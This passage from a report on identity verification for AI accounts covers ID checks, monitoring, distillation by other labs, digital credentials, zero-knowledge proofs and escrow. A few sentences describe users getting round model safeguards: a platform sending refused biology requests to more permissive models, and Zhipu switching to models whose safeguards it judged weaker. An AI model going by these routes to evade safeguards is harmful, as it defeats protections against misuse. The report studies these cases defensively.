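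American rules on cold medicine suggest how people might respond to such limits. Since 2006, buyers of products containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, have had to show photo identification, and the law limits how much each person can buy. GAO reported in 2013 that the number of illegal drug laboratories fell after state and federal restrictions took effect but later rose again, partly because producers recruited groups of people to each buy the permitted amount. Checking identification helped enforce the limit on each person but did not stop groups from combining their purchases.

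### Tracing the person behind an account

Vehicle rental firms have long asked for a driving licence, and their records can help investigators identify a customer after an attack. In 1993, investigators of the World Trade Center bombing found a fragment of the van that had carried the bomb and traced it to a rental firm. Mohammad Salameh had rented the van in his own name, and the FBI arrested him six days after the bombing, when he came back for his deposit.

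Timothy McVeigh used a forged licence with a false name to rent the truck for the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, but people at the rental shop could describe him. A motel manager recognised the resulting sketch, and McVeigh had signed in at the motel under his real name.

An AI company's record can be useful in the same way even if the name on it is wrong. The selfie may show the real user, and a stranger who was paid to pass the check can tell the police who paid. Providers can also trace people through other data. Anthropic linked accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through data attached to their requests, apparently without any identity document.

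### Deterrence

The evidence that compulsory identification deters people is weaker. Mexico began requiring people to register their SIM cards in 2009, largely to stop extortion and kidnappers' calls. It repealed the requirement three years later, after an assessment found that it hadn't helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute these crimes, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

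South Korea's law requiring large websites to identify commenters had, at best, a small effect on malicious comments. The country's communications regulator found that they fell from about 14% to 13% of all comments in the first year.

Neither case closely matches AI accounts. A kidnapper can use a stolen phone, and a rude comment is a much smaller offence than an attack on a bank. Identification probably deters curious teenagers and impulsive employees more than professional criminals, who can pay someone else to show their face. An AI company could measure the deterrent effect by introducing the check in some countries before others and comparing how many accounts it later bans for serious misuse.

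### Models that need no account

Anyone can download some capable models and run them on their own computer or a rented one, and the developer can't check who uses them or take them back. For example, Avis reports that the German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri on 3 October 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

A ban has limited effect because the banned person can switch to a model that doesn't require an account. Users already change models when one refuses to help. The developer of the life scientists' platform had it send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

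Weak account controls at one company can create a problem for everyone if they allow its model to be distilled. The US agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their makers release them openly. This argument favours Anthropic's commercial interests, but people can download an openly released model without proving their identity.

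Supporters of identity checks can reply that the checks still matter while the strongest models are available only from their developers. The distillation campaigns are good evidence for this. Alibaba and Moonshot make their own capable models and could download many others, yet they ran thousands of false accounts to get access to Claude. They probably would not have done this if they could have downloaded a model as good.

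If a downloadable model matches a hosted one after nine months, checking the hosted model's customers gives defenders nine months to prepare. This helps only if they use the time, for instance to fix the security flaws that the hosted model can find. The case for checking customers is strongest for the newest model and weakens as downloadable models catch up. A provider could therefore drop the requirement for an older model once anyone can download an equally capable one.

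Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. This may show that vetting a small group of customers works, or only that copiers found the public models good enough. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, which is open to the public, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

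### Checking again and watching use

A provider can ask customers to prove their identity more than once. Banks already do something similar, and EU rules that apply from July 2027 will require them to update their information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on other customers at least every five years.

That is far too slow for AI accounts. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, attackers collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. More frequent checks would catch some sold accounts, because the buyer would have to find the seller again. But the seller can be paid to take another verification selfie, and a stolen API key keeps working even if its owner passes every check.

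#### Asking only suspicious accounts

Anthropic can require identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. A made-up example shows the advantage. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its document check stops 90% of fraudulent users and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. Its monitoring flags 80% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones.

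| | Check everyone | Check only flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for documents | 1,000,000 | 5,795 |
| Fraudulent accounts stopped | 900 | 720 |
| Honest people refused | 49,950 | About 250 |

The selective check stops a fifth fewer fraudulent accounts, but it refuses only about 1/200 as many honest people. The provider also has far fewer passport pictures to protect. The main weakness is that the provider has to see suspicious use before it checks anyone. That may be acceptable for an ordinary chatbot, but not for a tool that a customer could use to do serious damage on the first day, so providers have good reason to check everyone who wants access to one.

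#### What monitoring misses

Monitoring can find misuse by customers whose identity nobody has questioned. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025, after the group had started using Claude.

Some misuse looks innocent in any single conversation. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception wasn't visible in any one exchange. To catch such misuse, a provider has to look at the account as a whole.

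Some customers also have agreements under which nobody keeps the content of their requests. The life scientists' platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Keeping the content would make this abuse easier to find but would reduce the privacy of honest customers.

Monitoring also leads to mistakes, and the customer may never learn of them. The three US agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that every wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Being asked for identification is more annoying, but the customer at least learns that something is wrong and has a way to fix it.

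For its most sensitive uses, Anthropic combines the two approaches. According to Avis, organisations in its Cyber Verification Program must pass a check and let the company keep their data to monitor for misuse. The company's threat report reaches a similar conclusion about advanced biology, where it found that filters alone couldn't distinguish harmful from useful research.

Identity checks and monitoring also complement each other in ordinary cases. Suppose Maria's key suddenly sends fifty times its usual number of requests from a country where the start-up has no staff. The provider can suspend the key at once without knowing who Maria is. But it then has to decide who should get a new key, and a thief who has taken over her email account can answer a message as easily as she can. If the provider has already verified Maria, it can check her face or document again before restoring access.

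## Digital credentials and other ways to verify with less data

Before the provider restores Maria's access, it only has to know that she is the person who opened the account, which doesn't require another picture of her identity card. She could use a digital credential, which is a statement about a person that its issuer signs cryptographically and software can verify. Some credentials would let her prove, without giving her name, that she has no other account with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept them.

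### Reading the chip with a phone

The smallest change would be to keep the passport and drop the photograph. Maria scans the machine-readable zone and holds the passport against her phone, which reads the chip by short-range radio (NFC). Software then checks the signature, as described in "How identity documents are forged or misused, and how this is detected". The passport office doesn't learn about the check, because anyone can verify its signature with a public key.

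This gives the provider much better evidence but almost as much data. The issuer signs separate hashes for the portrait and the text, so a provider could verify the text without taking the portrait. But the text is a single block containing the name, nationality, date of birth and passport number, so Maria can't show only her age. And without the portrait, the provider couldn't tell if her sister was using the passport.

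The documents that can be checked by NFC also vary by country. *NFC based ID verification*, a help page from a company that offers such checks, lists the identity card, passport and driving licence for Algeria, but only the passport for Andorra and only the residence permit for Albania.

### Logging in through a bank or the state

The provider could instead rely on an organisation that has already identified Maria. She chooses BankID on the provider's website, opens the app on her phone, sees which company is asking and enters her code. The login service then sends the provider a signed message with her name and personal number, so the provider never handles her ID card or an image of her face.

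The login service learns that Maria has signed up with an AI company, and when. The provider also receives her personal number, which can be used to link her records and which a photograph of her Swedish passport would also have revealed. This method therefore does more to protect her facial image than to prevent her records from being linked.

A check that relies on a digital ID login fails if a criminal starts the login, phones the ID's owner and persuades her to approve it. It also works only where people have such logins. Persona's *Digital ID*, a sales page from the contractor that OpenAI and Anthropic use, lists more than 5.5 million users of Denmark's MitID and more than 5 million of Singapore's Singpass. Those schemes cover nearly everyone in Denmark and Singapore, but they are no use for checking a programmer in Kampala.

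### Wallets that show only selected facts

A digital wallet is an app that stores credentials from one or more issuers and lets the holder choose which facts to show. Suppose Maria's contains ten facts about her, and a provider wants to know only whether she is over 18. One common method works like this:

1. The issuer adds a long random number to each fact, hashes each combination and signs the list of ten hashes. Maria's phone stores the facts, the random numbers and the signed list.
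2. When the provider asks, her phone sends the words "over 18", the random number that belongs to them, and the signed list.
3. The provider computes the hash, finds it on the list and checks the issuer's signature.
4. The phone signs a fresh challenge with a private key tied to the credential, which shows that nobody has merely copied the data.

The other nine hashes reveal nothing. Without the random numbers, the provider could hash every common Swedish surname until one matched.

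The signed list is the weak point because it is the same every time. Two companies that compare their lists can tell they have the same customer, even if neither knows her name. The issuer can prevent this by giving Maria a stack of credentials with different random numbers, so her phone uses a new one each time. The issuer normally doesn't learn where she uses them. But if the issuer recorded which ones it gave her, a company could still find out who she is by sending it a signed list.

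Selective disclosure also doesn't stop a company from asking for all ten facts, and a customer who needs the account will probably share them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) that people can't choose who issues their driving licence, and that nobody has yet settled how to prevent abuse by those who ask to see it.

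### The German card's pseudonyms

The German identity card, which has had an online function since 2010, limits what companies can read from it. A company has to apply to a federal office for a certificate that lists the facts it may read, and the card's chip checks the certificate before releasing any data. The customer sees the request on a screen and enters a six-digit PIN.

The company can ask for a pseudonym instead of a name. The chip computes the pseudonym from its own secret number and the company's number. In a toy version, the chip raises the company's number to the power of the secret number and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. If the secret number is 6, a company with the number 5 gets the pseudonym 8 (5^6 = 15,625, which leaves 8), and a company with the number 7 gets 4 (7^6 = 117,649, which leaves 4).

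The first company will see the pseudonym 8 again whenever this customer returns, so it can enforce a ban without knowing who the customer is. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret in a minute. The real card uses a related calculation with numbers far too large for that, so the two companies can't tell that their pseudonyms came from the same card. The state takes no part in the login and doesn't learn of it.

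But the secret is tied to the card, not the person. A banned customer who reports the card lost gets a new one with a new pseudonym. The same trick kept the trade in Swedish passports going. A customer can also lend out the card and PIN, since the login doesn't compare faces.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a provider allows one account per person, and Maria wants to prove that she has a valid credential and hasn't already used it there. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, sketch one way to do it:

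1. Maria proves her identity to an issuer. Her phone creates a secret number and computes a public key from it, and the issuer adds the key to a public list, without her name.
2. When she signs up with the provider, her phone proves that it has the secret for one of the keys on the list, but not which one.
3. The phone also computes a code, called a nullifier, from the secret and the provider's name, and proves that it used the same secret. The nullifier works like the German pseudonym.
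4. The provider looks for this nullifier among those it has stored. If it isn't there, Maria gets her account. If she tries again, the same nullifier comes up and the provider refuses.

One classic method for the second step is fairly simple. To prove that it has the secret for a single key, the phone first sends a value computed from a new random number. The provider replies with a random question, and the phone's answer combines the random number with the secret. The provider can check the answer against the public key, but can't extract the secret because it doesn't know the random number. Someone without the secret could prepare for only one question in advance, and can't predict which one the provider will pick.

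To hide which key is Maria's, the phone goes through this exchange for every key on the list at once. It may choose the questions for the other keys itself, and so prepare those answers, as long as all the questions add up to the number the provider sent. It can't choose the one remaining question, and can answer it only with a real secret. This would be cumbersome for a list of a million keys, but newer methods give much shorter proofs.

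The provider learns that one of the million people on the list wants an account and hasn't had one before. The issuer learns nothing, and can't identify Maria even if it compares records with the provider.

However, the mathematics protects only the credential. If Maria pays with a card in her own name, the provider still knows who she is, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still track people through their browsers. The proof also shows only that somebody has the secret, so it works equally well for a thief with her unlocked phone or a murderer who enrolled with the issuer using one of Anthony Beard's passports.

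### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed using such proofs to show that an online account belongs to a real person. They argued that AI can imitate a person's writing, face and behaviour online, but can't turn up at an office or break modern cryptography. Under their proposal, an issuer must give each person at most one personhood credential, and its use must be impossible to trace or link across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. To limit theft and sale, the credentials would expire or holders would have to prove from time to time that they still have them.

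The issuer could check government documents, biometrics or an applicant's social connections. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. But a person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts with a provider that accepts them all. Alibaba would have needed nearly 5,000 people to replace its first pool of Claude accounts if each person were limited to one account. If each person could use credentials from five issuers, it would have needed about 1,000. A provider could reduce the problem by choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

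Similar systems existed before, mostly to stop people from voting more than once in online communities built on blockchains. A later paper, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes one called Idena, which gives participants a test meant to distinguish humans from machines. Such tests become less reliable as AI models improve.

Later comments have focused more on the issuers than on the cryptography. Nouran Soliman, who co-wrote the paper, warned in MIT's *3 Questions* that power could concentrate in a single issuer that some people don't trust. DiResta, another co-author, still supports the idea in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* but expects people to sell or rent out verified accounts. She reports that the founder of one private issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". A provider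 that relied on that issuer to limit each person to one ID would have had no working limit.

DiResta also fears that companies will demand credentials for more purposes. The American Social Security card once carried a notice that it was not for identification, but the number later became necessary for taxes, banking and student loans. In a survey that DiResta helped conduct, over three-quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials with banks or health services, but only about a quarter were willing to use them on social media. It's hard to guess which of these an AI account resembles more, since people use chatbots both to ask about symptoms and to write jokes.

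### The European wallet in December 2026

The largest deployment, the European Digital Identity Wallet, is running late. EU law requires every member state to offer the wallet within 24 months of the first detailed rules taking effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's state information system authority (RIA). That makes the deadline 24 December 2026. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the wallet is now likely to arrive in the first half of 2027.

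Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) had given a slightly more positive picture in September, with a headline saying that three of the 27 countries had delivered. The two reports may count different things, since a country can have a working but uncertified app. France Identité, for example, is already in use, and France is expanding it into an official wallet, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, a guide by the compliance firm GDPR Local.

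Certification seems to account for much of the delay. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as writing that in early 2026 no wallet had been "deployed or certified" and the specification was unfinished. ENISA began consulting on a draft certification scheme in April, according to the EU portal Interoperable Europe, and the European Commission was still working on the requirements in December.

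Digital rights groups don't think the safeguards are ready either, and warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. That worry is reasonable for any wallet that shows the same signed list twice.

GDPR Local expects that banks, telephone companies and large online platforms will have to accept the wallet from around November 2027. It isn't clear that this duty would cover an AI company that sells API access. Some American states issue mobile driving licences, but NIST still lists security, privacy and interoperability among the open questions. Sweden's new Sverige-id isn't open to private companies yet. An AI company that wanted to accept digital credentials today would therefore have to use separate national schemes, though Persona offers a single integration that connects its clients to the major ones.

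### Why AI companies refuse digital IDs

Neither company gives a reason. OpenAI lists mobile driving licences and digital identity cards in the same line as photocopies, screenshots and scans, which suggests it had in mind a customer who photographs another phone's screen. Anthropic lists digital IDs separately, but its instructions also assume that the customer is holding a physical document. The most likely explanation is that both companies wrote these rules for a check based on photographs.

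The technology can't be the main obstacle, since the AI companies' own contractor, Persona, sells it. On its sales page, Persona lists California's mobile licence, France Identité and Belgium's itsme among the schemes it supports, and describes digital IDs as harder to fake than physical ones. Persona has an interest in saying this, but the claim is true of properly signed credentials.

Another plausible reason is that a photograph works for customers from most countries, while the digital schemes that Persona names come from only about a dozen. Another is that a picture of a face is useful in an appeal or in a police investigation, where knowing only that a customer is over 18 would not help.

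Accepting digital IDs also wouldn't stop forgers as long as the company still accepted photographs of documents. The weakest-issuer argument applies here too, because a forger who can't fake a Danish login will instead photograph a fake Danish licence, or a fake licence from a country with no digital scheme. The benefits would go to honest customers, who would fail checks less often and hand over less data. That is a good reason to offer digital IDs, but it probably isn't why AI companies introduced identity checks.

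OpenAI does use cryptography to protect accounts after the identity check. Members of its restricted security programme must log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The private key stays on the device, which makes it much harder to steal a login through a fake website.

### Banning or tracing a customer without a name

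A provider can use a pseudonym to keep out a customer it has banned, but not to warn other providers or help the police identify the customer. Adler and colleagues chose these limits deliberately. They concede that people harmed by an AI agent can sue the person behind it only if they can identify that person, which a personhood credential alone doesn't let them do.

Other designs give up some privacy for more accountability. Several providers could share one company number, so that a customer has the same pseudonym with all of them and each can see the others' bans. The providers could then also combine their records of the customer's activity, and a mistaken ban would follow the customer to every provider sharing the number.

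Cryptographers have also designed credentials with no lasting pseudonym. Each visit leaves a different code, and the provider puts the codes from abusive visits on a blacklist. On each later visit, the customer gives a zero-knowledge proof that none of the listed codes came from her credential. This protects privacy very well but suits AI companies poorly, because they often recognise misuse only by looking at an account as a whole.

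Tracing requires someone who can link a pseudonym to the person behind it. In Austria, a public authority derives a different identifier for each area of government from one underlying number per person. Government offices can't convert one identifier into another, but the authority can compute them all. That makes tracing easy, and a future government could use the same system to trace anyone.

Escrow is a compromise between anonymity and identification. When a customer signs up, her phone encrypts her name with the public key of an outside body. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted name matches the one on her credential without revealing it. The provider stores the encrypted name but can't read it. After a serious crime, a court can order the outside body to decrypt it. The decryption key can be split between, for example, a court, a privacy regulator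 and a charity, so that none of them can decrypt a name alone.

| Design | Ban by one provider | Ban shared with others | Tracing through the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pseudonym for each provider | Yes, while the secret stays the same | No | No |
| One pseudonym for a group of providers | Yes, while the secret stays the same | Yes | No |
| Proof of not being on a blacklist | Yes, while the secret stays the same | Possible with a shared blacklist | No |
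| Identifiers derived by an authority | Yes | Only with the authority's help | Yes, by the authority |
| Separate pseudonyms with escrow | Yes, while the secret stays the same | No | Yes, if the key holders cooperate |

Under escrow, legislators could widen the list of crimes that justify decrypting a name, as they widened the uses of the Social Security number. It is also unclear which country's court should decide whether to decrypt a name when a Swede uses an American company's model to attack a bank in Seoul. And the decrypted name belongs to the person who was issued the credential, who may only have sold it or had it stolen. But an encrypted name is still a considerable improvement on current practice, in which a contractor may keep a picture of Maria's passport for a year or longer.

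### Matching the evidence to the risk

DiResta argues that high-stakes services should require strong credentials, while much of the internet should stay open to people who present none. AI companies might apply this as follows.

| Use | Suitable evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | None, or a personhood credential for free allowances; proof of age where the law requires it | One mistaken admission does little harm, and there are far too many customers to investigate |
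| Advanced API use | A pseudonym limited to one account per person; for firms, a register entry and proof of authority; a name if the account looks suspicious | The provider mainly needs to limit mass sign-ups and keep banned customers out |
| Restricted security tools | A verified name, from a chip or a strong state login, with a face comparison; evidence of the person's work and authorisation; a hardware login key | One customer can do serious damage on the first day |
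| Large training runs | The company's owners, payments and end users; the signatory's identity and authority | The customer is a company, and its employee's passport shows little about it |

The second row is the hardest to put into practice. Most API customers don't have a credential that produces pseudonyms, so the provider would have to keep accepting photographs as an alternative, and people with false documents would choose that option. The provider could give accounts verified by photograph a lower spending limit until they had some history. This would be unfair to honest customers from countries without digital schemes, though less unfair than refusing them.

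Anonymity makes little sense for restricted security tools, because the provider has to judge an applicant's record of reported vulnerabilities, and that record must be tied to a name or at least a well-known pseudonym. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI already unlocks more powerful capabilities at higher levels of verification, and in April the highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. A hardware key suits such users well because they can lend it to a colleague but can't email a copy to someone abroad.

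For a large training run, a digital credential would mostly save paperwork. Businesses are also supposed to be able to use the European wallet, so a company might one day present a signed statement that an employee is authorized to sign on its behalf. A zero-knowledge proof could show that no declared owner lives in a restricted country, without naming the owners. But it would cover only declared owners, so the provider would still have to trace where the money comes from and visit the office, as described in "Finding the company behind a compute rental".
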